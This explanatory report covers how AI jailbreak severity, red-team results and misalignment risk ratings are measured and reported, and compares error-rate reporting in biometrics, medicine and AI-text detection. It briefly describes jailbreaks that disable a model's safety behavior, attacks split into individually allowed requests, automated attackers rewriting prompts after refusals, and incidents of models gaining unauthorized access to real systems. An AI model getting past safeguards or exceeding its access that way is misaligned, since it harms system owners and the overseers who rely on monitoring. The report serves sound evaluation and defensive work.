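After the suspension, Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, began work on a common way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. The draft that Anthropic published in early July has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. An assessor scores four things:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools they already have.
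- Breadth is the number of different attacks it works for.
- Ease of weaponization is how little skill and effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a real attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

The sum of the scores determines the level. Assessors may raise the level if they think the scores understate the danger, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the result is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If each additional point on a score also represents a several-fold increase, adding the scores amounts to multiplying the underlying quantities, much as one would to estimate expected harm.

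Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes some of the worked examples. A public prompt that switches off a model's safety behavior for many kinds of attack gets CJS-4. Another example's rating depends on the date. Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find it before then would have been severe, but one that does so today rates zero because every scanner already detects the flaw.

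A report that 1% of attacks succeed estimates the miss rate, while the scale's capability gain and breadth help estimate how much harm a miss would do. By Anthropic's account of the Amazon paper, the technique that led to two models being taken off the market added no capability, so it would probably have been a CJS-0. The government might have scored it differently, but the two sides could at least have argued about a specific question, whether other models could do the same.

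None of the four scores measures how much blocking the technique would hinder harmless users. That burden was Moussouris's main objection in the "fix this code" case. Two equally severe jailbreaks could call for opposite responses if blocking one inconveniences nobody but blocking the other stops programmers from repairing their software.

What counts as a miss also depends on policy. Testers from the firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic's review found that one consisted of finding and patching a flaw, which its policy allows. In the other ten, the testers had split an attack into requests that are each allowed on their own. Under a stricter policy, the same transcripts would have counted as successful attacks.

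### How evidence becomes a "low" risk rating

Companies also condense their evidence into words. Under its safety framework, Anthropic assesses the risk that its models cause serious harm by acting against their developers' intentions. The Fable 5 system card works through possible routes to such harm, including the model undermining research at another AI developer. The card lists reasons to think this unlikely and rates the strength of each. The model's probable lack of any such motive is a "moderate" mitigating factor, as are the limits on that kind of use. Monitoring is a "weak" one because Anthropic sees little of what happens at other companies. The overall verdict, "very low", is based on judgment rather than a formula. For the first 16 days, the card's summary mistakenly said "low", although the section it summarized said "very low".

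In August, Anthropic raised the rating from "very low" to "low" after disclosing incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. It said that its uncertainty had grown, but it believed that its arguments probably still supported a lower rating. The change therefore reflected less confidence in the assessment rather than a higher best estimate of the risk, but readers can't tell that from the ratings alone.

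The evaluation group METR reviewed the August assessment in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Its best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that the company withheld from the public version.

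METR and Anthropic agreed on the rating but not on how well the evidence supported it, which affects how long the rating stays valid. A rating that relies on the model's limited abilities expires when a more capable model arrives, while one that relies on monitoring could last longer if the monitor still works on the new model. A measured catch rate at a stated false positive rate would let a reviewer check the monitoring part of the argument, though it wouldn't measure the model's motives or abilities.

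### How people read error rates

Readers can misinterpret even a complete and accurate figure. In *Interpretation by Physicians of Clinical Laboratory Results* (1978), Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys told 60 doctors and medical students about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test with a 5% false positive rate, then asked how likely someone who tests positive is to have the disease. The answer is about 2%, even if the test misses nobody. Only 11 of the 60 got it right, and 27 answered 95%. An official who reads that a monitor has a 5% false positive rate could easily make the same mistake and conclude that 95% of its alarms are real.

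The wording makes a large difference. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, gave people problems of this kind either as percentages or as counts, such as 10 out of every 1,000 women. The share of correct solutions rose from 16% with percentages to 46% with counts, which is still less than half.

Privacy parameters are even harder to interpret. Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021) surveyed 2,424 people for *"I need a better description"* and found that they cared about the leaks that differential privacy prevents. But the descriptions companies and agencies used gave people haphazard, sometimes misleading expectations of what differential privacy would protect them from.

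Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues (2023) tested ways to explain ε to 963 participants in *What Are the Chances?* The most effective explanations told people how many times in 100 an observer would come to believe something about them if they shared their data, and how many times if they didn't. These two frequencies are an attacker's true and false positive rates, which together make one point on a tradeoff curve. Participants who saw them understood the risk better than those who saw examples of noisy outputs or a standard description without ε, and they became less willing to share as the protection weakened. A regulator who receives a μ could convert it into odds like these.

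These experiments suggest that a laboratory that publishes a curve should also express a few of its points as counts, for example how many real and false alarms to expect among 100,000 requests. None of the experiments tested whether people can read a whole curve.

### When schools act on a false positive rate

Schools have faced such decisions with AI-text detectors, which look for signs of AI in the writing itself and don't need a watermark. Turnitin, whose software checks student work for plagiarism, added a detector in 2023 and put its false positive rate at 1%. Vanderbilt University, which had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022, calculated that a 1% rate could have meant about 750 false accusations, and switched the detector off.

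Whether that was right depends, as before, on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose that 10% of the 75,000 papers were AI-written and that the detector caught 85% of those. It would flag 6,375 papers correctly and 675 wrongly, so 90% of its flags would be right, a far higher share than any monitor for rare attacks could achieve. But if the university punished every flagged student, the detector would be worth using only if a false accusation were less than about nine times as bad as a missed paper. Many teachers would consider it much worse than that. If a flag led only to a conversation about the essay, a false one would do less harm, and the detector could be worth using.

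A single error rate can also hide differences between groups. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors, not including Turnitin's, on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English-language exam. On average, the detectors wrongly labeled 61% of these essays AI-generated, but they made few mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. A school with many foreign students would need the false positive rate for those students, because the average over all essays could be much lower.

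In January 2023, OpenAI released a detector for AI-written text and published both of its error rates. The tool caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. A teacher could calculate from these two numbers that a flag raises the odds of AI use by a factor of only 2.9. If the teacher thought a student was 10% likely to have used AI, a flag would raise that to only 24%. OpenAI withdrew the tool six months later because of its low accuracy.

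## How do other fields report detector performance, and what speaks against full curves for AI?

Both biometrics (recognizing people by face, voice or fingerprint) and medicine have written rules for reporting detector errors. Biometric testers are expected to publish something close to a full curve, while medical guidelines call for less.

### Face and speaker recognition

A face recognition system gives two photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score passes a threshold. Its false positive rate (FPR), called the false match rate, is the share of different-person pairs that it accepts. Its false negative rate (FNR), called the false non-match rate, is the share of same-person pairs that it rejects. Patrick Grother, who runs face recognition tests at the US standards institute NIST, said that a single percentage can't express accuracy (GCN, 2018).

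ISO/IEC's international standard *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021) requires testers to report both rates over the whole range of thresholds they tested. It recommends a detection error tradeoff (DET) plot, a tradeoff curve usually drawn on stretched axes. On one common scale, detectors whose scores follow bell curves appear as straight lines. Detectors A and B from the discussion of single numbers would appear on that scale as lines with different slopes that cross at an FPR of 6.7%.

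The standard "deprecates" single-number summaries such as the AUC. Testers who want an overall figure must base it on operational facts, such as the cost of each error, and explain the calculation. They must also describe the test subjects, conditions and thresholds. They must estimate the uncertainty, but reporting it is optional. According to iTeh Standards' *Biometric performance testing and reporting*, the standard's users include procurement teams, researchers and regulators.

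Face recognition tests still report a single number alongside the curve because buyers want to compare products. NIST's face verification test covers more than 350 algorithms, and Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* quotes the usual measure, the false non-match rate at a false match rate of one in a million. NIST's slides on searching large photo collections explain that accuracy at a threshold suits automated uses, such as aircraft boarding, where false positives must be rare and people seldom intervene. When a person will review a list of candidates, testers often report how frequently the right face is among the top few.

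For speaker recognition, NIST (2024) uses a cost as its main measure. It counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad and calculates

cost = FNR + FPR · (1 − π)/π,

where π is the share of recordings that contain the speaker in question. A system that rejects every recording has a cost of 1. NIST averages the cost for π = 1% and π = 0.5%. Each system has to report likelihood ratios, and NIST applies the thresholds itself, so a system with a good curve but inaccurate likelihood ratios gets a poor result. If detectors A and B reported accurate ratios, their costs would be 0.96 and 0.59. The AUC would put them in the opposite order. These results are meant mainly for researchers, who can see the base rates and costs behind the number and substitute their own.

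### Masks and printed photographs

The false match rate counts only strangers who don't try to look like somebody else. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group for secure logins, warns in its certification rules, *Biometrics Requirements* (2025), that this rate gives no information about dedicated attacks. It therefore sets a separate limit for attacks with fakes, such as masks. At the lowest level for login devices, the system may accept at most 1% of strangers, reject at most 7% of rightful users and accept at most 15% of fakes. At the highest level, the limits are 0.01%, 5% and 7%. For the first two rates, the upper end of an 80% confidence interval must be below the limit, so passing is harder with a small test.

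A NIST test of software that detects such fakes is the closest parallel to AI safety testing. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) tested 82 algorithms on about 20,000 attack images and videos and 21,000 genuine ones. It plotted a separate tradeoff curve for each type of attack and added two summary numbers. The first, the miss rate at a 1% FPR, suits automatic border gates, where delays are disruptive and fraud is rare. The second, the FPR at a 1% miss rate, suits banks, which lose more from fraud. The table gives the best result any algorithm achieved against people trying to avoid recognition.

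| Type of attack | Misses at a 1% FPR | FPR at 1% misses |
|---|---|---|
| Protective face mask | 0% | 0% |
| Printed or displayed photo | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| The same, zoomed in to hide the frame | 6% | 5.2% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 5% | 1.4% |
| Undisclosed (type 4) | 62% | 19% |

An average over all these attacks would hide the last row, which is the one an attacker would look for.

### Medical tests

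More than 300 journals endorse STARD, a checklist for articles about the accuracy of medical tests. The EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles* (2015) asks authors to explain their cut-off and say whether they chose it in advance. It also asks for accuracy estimates with a measure of uncertainty, such as a 95% confidence interval, and a table of test results against patients' true conditions. Readers can use the table to calculate both error rates and the precision at a different base rate.

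No item in STARD, the reporting checklist for diagnostic accuracy studies, requires an ROC curve. The title or abstract must include at least one measure of accuracy, and the AUC is one of the listed options. Doctors usually receive a test with its cut-off already fixed, so the error rates at that cut-off matter more to them than the rest of the curve does. Researchers who want to move the cut-off also need the error rates at other cut-offs, which STARD doesn't require studies to report.

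Newer guidelines add requirements for AI. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) introduces 18 new or modified items, on topics such as the datasets, how the AI was evaluated, and fairness. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (2024) has 27 items for studies of prediction models, and its intended readers include editors, policymakers and patients.

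Medical statisticians also use decision curves, which show whether a test is worth using. They plot

net benefit = π · TPR − w · (1 − π) · FPR

for a range of values of w, the harm of a false alarm relative to the benefit of catching a case. Suppose that 10% of patients have a cancer, and that a test catches 84% of them with a 16% FPR. A doctor who would accept nine unnecessary biopsies to find one cancer has w = 1/9. The net benefit is then 0.068, as good as finding 6.8 cancers per 100 patients with no unnecessary biopsies. Sending everybody for a biopsy would have a net benefit of zero. But a doctor who would accept 99 unnecessary biopsies should skip the test and send everybody, because that gives 0.091 and the test only 0.083.

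### Does a curve cost too much to measure?

AI companies could object to publishing curves because of cost, disclosure, ranking and selective reporting. Privacy researchers have raised the last two objections. Gomez and colleagues rejected full curves as a reporting standard partly because curves can cross, and Kaissis and colleagues complained that researchers can pick a flattering false positive rate. The cost and disclosure objections here are inferences from testing practice, not a particular critic's arguments.

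Low error rates take many trials to measure. ISO/IEC's rule of thumb is that a reasonably precise estimate needs at least 30 errors, which at a false positive rate of 0.01% takes 300,000 harmless cases. Biometric testers can get many trials from relatively few people, because photographs of 2,000 people can be combined into almost two million pairs of strangers, although the pairs aren't fully independent. AI companies have no equivalent way to get more trials from a limited number of skilled attackers.

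Most of a detector's curve takes little extra work, however. Once a laboratory has scored its test cases to measure one operating point, it can get another by recounting them at a different threshold. Only the lowest false positive rates require more data, and a laboratory can end the curve where it no longer has enough.

The objection is stronger for effort curves. Testing 200 harmful goals with up to 1,000 attempts each can take 200,000 attempts. Forecasting from 100 attempts per goal, as SABER does, would cut this to 20,000, but the forecast depends on an assumption about how difficulty varies between goals. Expert attackers are expensive even when they make few attempts.

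### Would a curve help attackers?

If a company reports that attackers achieve 19% of their goals within 100 attempts, an attacker learns that repeated attempts are worthwhile and roughly how many to make.

NIST had a related problem when it tested software that detects fake faces. Ngan and colleagues originally planned to keep all the attack types secret, to discourage developers from tuning their software to them. After the test, they named the types that several developers' software detected well. For the others, they published the error rates without identifying the attacks.

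An AI company could do the same. A success rate doesn't reveal how an attack works, and attackers can find out for themselves that repeated attempts help. The curve might help an attacker choose the weakest of several chatbots, but so would a single published success rate. Separate curves for each kind of attack are riskier if the labels show where the defense is weakest, so the company could give those only to auditors and regulators.

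This secrecy keeps outsiders from judging whether an unnamed attack was strong. In METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, the examples withheld from the public made the company's monitoring look worse, so readers of the public version got too favorable a picture.

### How can buyers rank curves that cross?

Detectors' tradeoff curves also cross in NIST's results. Against the undisclosed type 4 attack, an algorithm from Kasikorn Labs had the lowest miss rate at a 1% false positive rate, while one from Aware had the lowest false positive rate at a 1% miss rate, so neither is better for both a border gate and a bank.

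Rules also need a single pass mark, because an inspector can check a fixed limit but not a requirement to have "a good curve". For example, Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* describes a draft that tightened the required false match rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000.

But a tester can publish the curve and still rank products at one point on it, and a buyer with different needs can rank them at another. A rule can also set several limits at once, as FIDO's does.

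Rankings by a single number are less stable than they look. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* (2026) reports that one algorithm placed 131st, 146th, 178th and 181st in four comparisons, which used different kinds of photographs.

### Can developers still choose flattering results?

An accurate curve can still mislead readers. Linear axes squeeze low error rates into a corner, so ISO/IEC advises against them when rates span several orders of magnitude. The choice of test cases matters more than the choice of axes. In NIST's test, the best miss rate for photographs was 0.9% when the frame was usually visible and 6% when it wasn't. A developer who tested only the first kind could publish a full curve that didn't show the higher miss rate.

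Companies can also choose whom to compare themselves with. After a NIST test, the face recognition company ROC (2025) advertised its algorithm as "the leading American-made solution", a comparison that leaves out foreign competitors.

The best remedy is to take these choices away from the developer. In NIST's iris recognition test, *IREX 10*, developers submit their software and NIST runs it on images it keeps private. In the speaker test, NIST averages the audio results over eight combinations of gender, language match and recording source, so a team can't report only its best combination. The rules also forbid teams from advertising their rank. FIDO Alliance rules let the vendor choose the threshold but require the same one for both error rates. Otherwise a vendor could measure how often strangers are accepted at a strict threshold and how often users are rejected at a loose one.

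Secret test sets are less useful for measuring performance against attackers who adapt. NIST's fake faces were archived images, so nobody could study an algorithm's outputs and improve the disguise. A fixed set of jailbreaks has the same weakness, even if the developer never sees it. Most of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke had looked strong against fixed attacks. An independent tester of AI systems would therefore need both secret test cases and attackers who are free to invent new methods.

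### A sample entry

Suppose a company runs a chatbot with a filter that blocks suspected attacks. An outside laboratory tests the filter on 1,000 recorded attacks and 100,000 ordinary requests drawn at random from a week's traffic. Staff read every blocked ordinary request and remove any real attacks from the count. All figures are invented, and 95% intervals are in brackets.

| Harmless requests blocked (FPR) | Recorded attacks blocked (TPR) | Per 100,000 requests, if 100 are attacks |
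|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (0.005–0.018%) | 52% (49–55%) | 52 attacks and 10 harmless requests blocked |
| 0.1% (0.08–0.12%) | 68% (65–71%) | 68 and 100 |
| 1% (0.94–1.06%) | 83% (81–85%) | 83 and 999 |
| 5% (4.9–5.1%) | 92% (90–94%) | 92 and 4,995 |

The intervals assume that the recorded attacks are independent. If a few people wrote most of them, the intervals for the TPR should be wider.

The laboratory then sets the filter to an FPR of 0.1% and attacks the whole system. A language model tries to achieve 200 harmful goals, rewriting its request after each refusal.

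| Attempts per goal | Goals achieved | Share (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 200 | 2% (1–5%) |
| 10 | 14 of 200 | 7% (4–11%) |
| 100 | 38 of 200 | 19% (14–25%) |
| 1,000 | 74 of 200 | 37% (30–44%) |

The entry also reports that twelve published jailbreak templates did worse than the automated attacker. Six hired experts, who knew how the filter worked but couldn't see its scores, spent 40 hours each on 20 of the goals and achieved nine. Nobody tried languages other than English. A judge model graded the answers, and staff checked every apparent success by hand. They also checked 300 apparent failures and found no overlooked successes, so probably no more than about 1% of the answers the judge counts as failures are actually successes.

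The headline reads: "At a 0.1% false positive rate, an automated attacker achieved 19% of harmful goals within 100 attempts." The company chose the 0.1% rate because it gets 100,000 requests a day and its support staff can handle about 100 complaints about wrongly blocked ones. It chose 100 attempts because it suspends an account after 100 refused requests.

The company could truthfully advertise that 98% of first attempts fail, but few attackers would stop after one. The AUC would average in false positive rates that the company will never use. If attackers can easily open new accounts, the suspension rule no longer limits them, and the company should use the 37% for 1,000 attempts as its headline instead.
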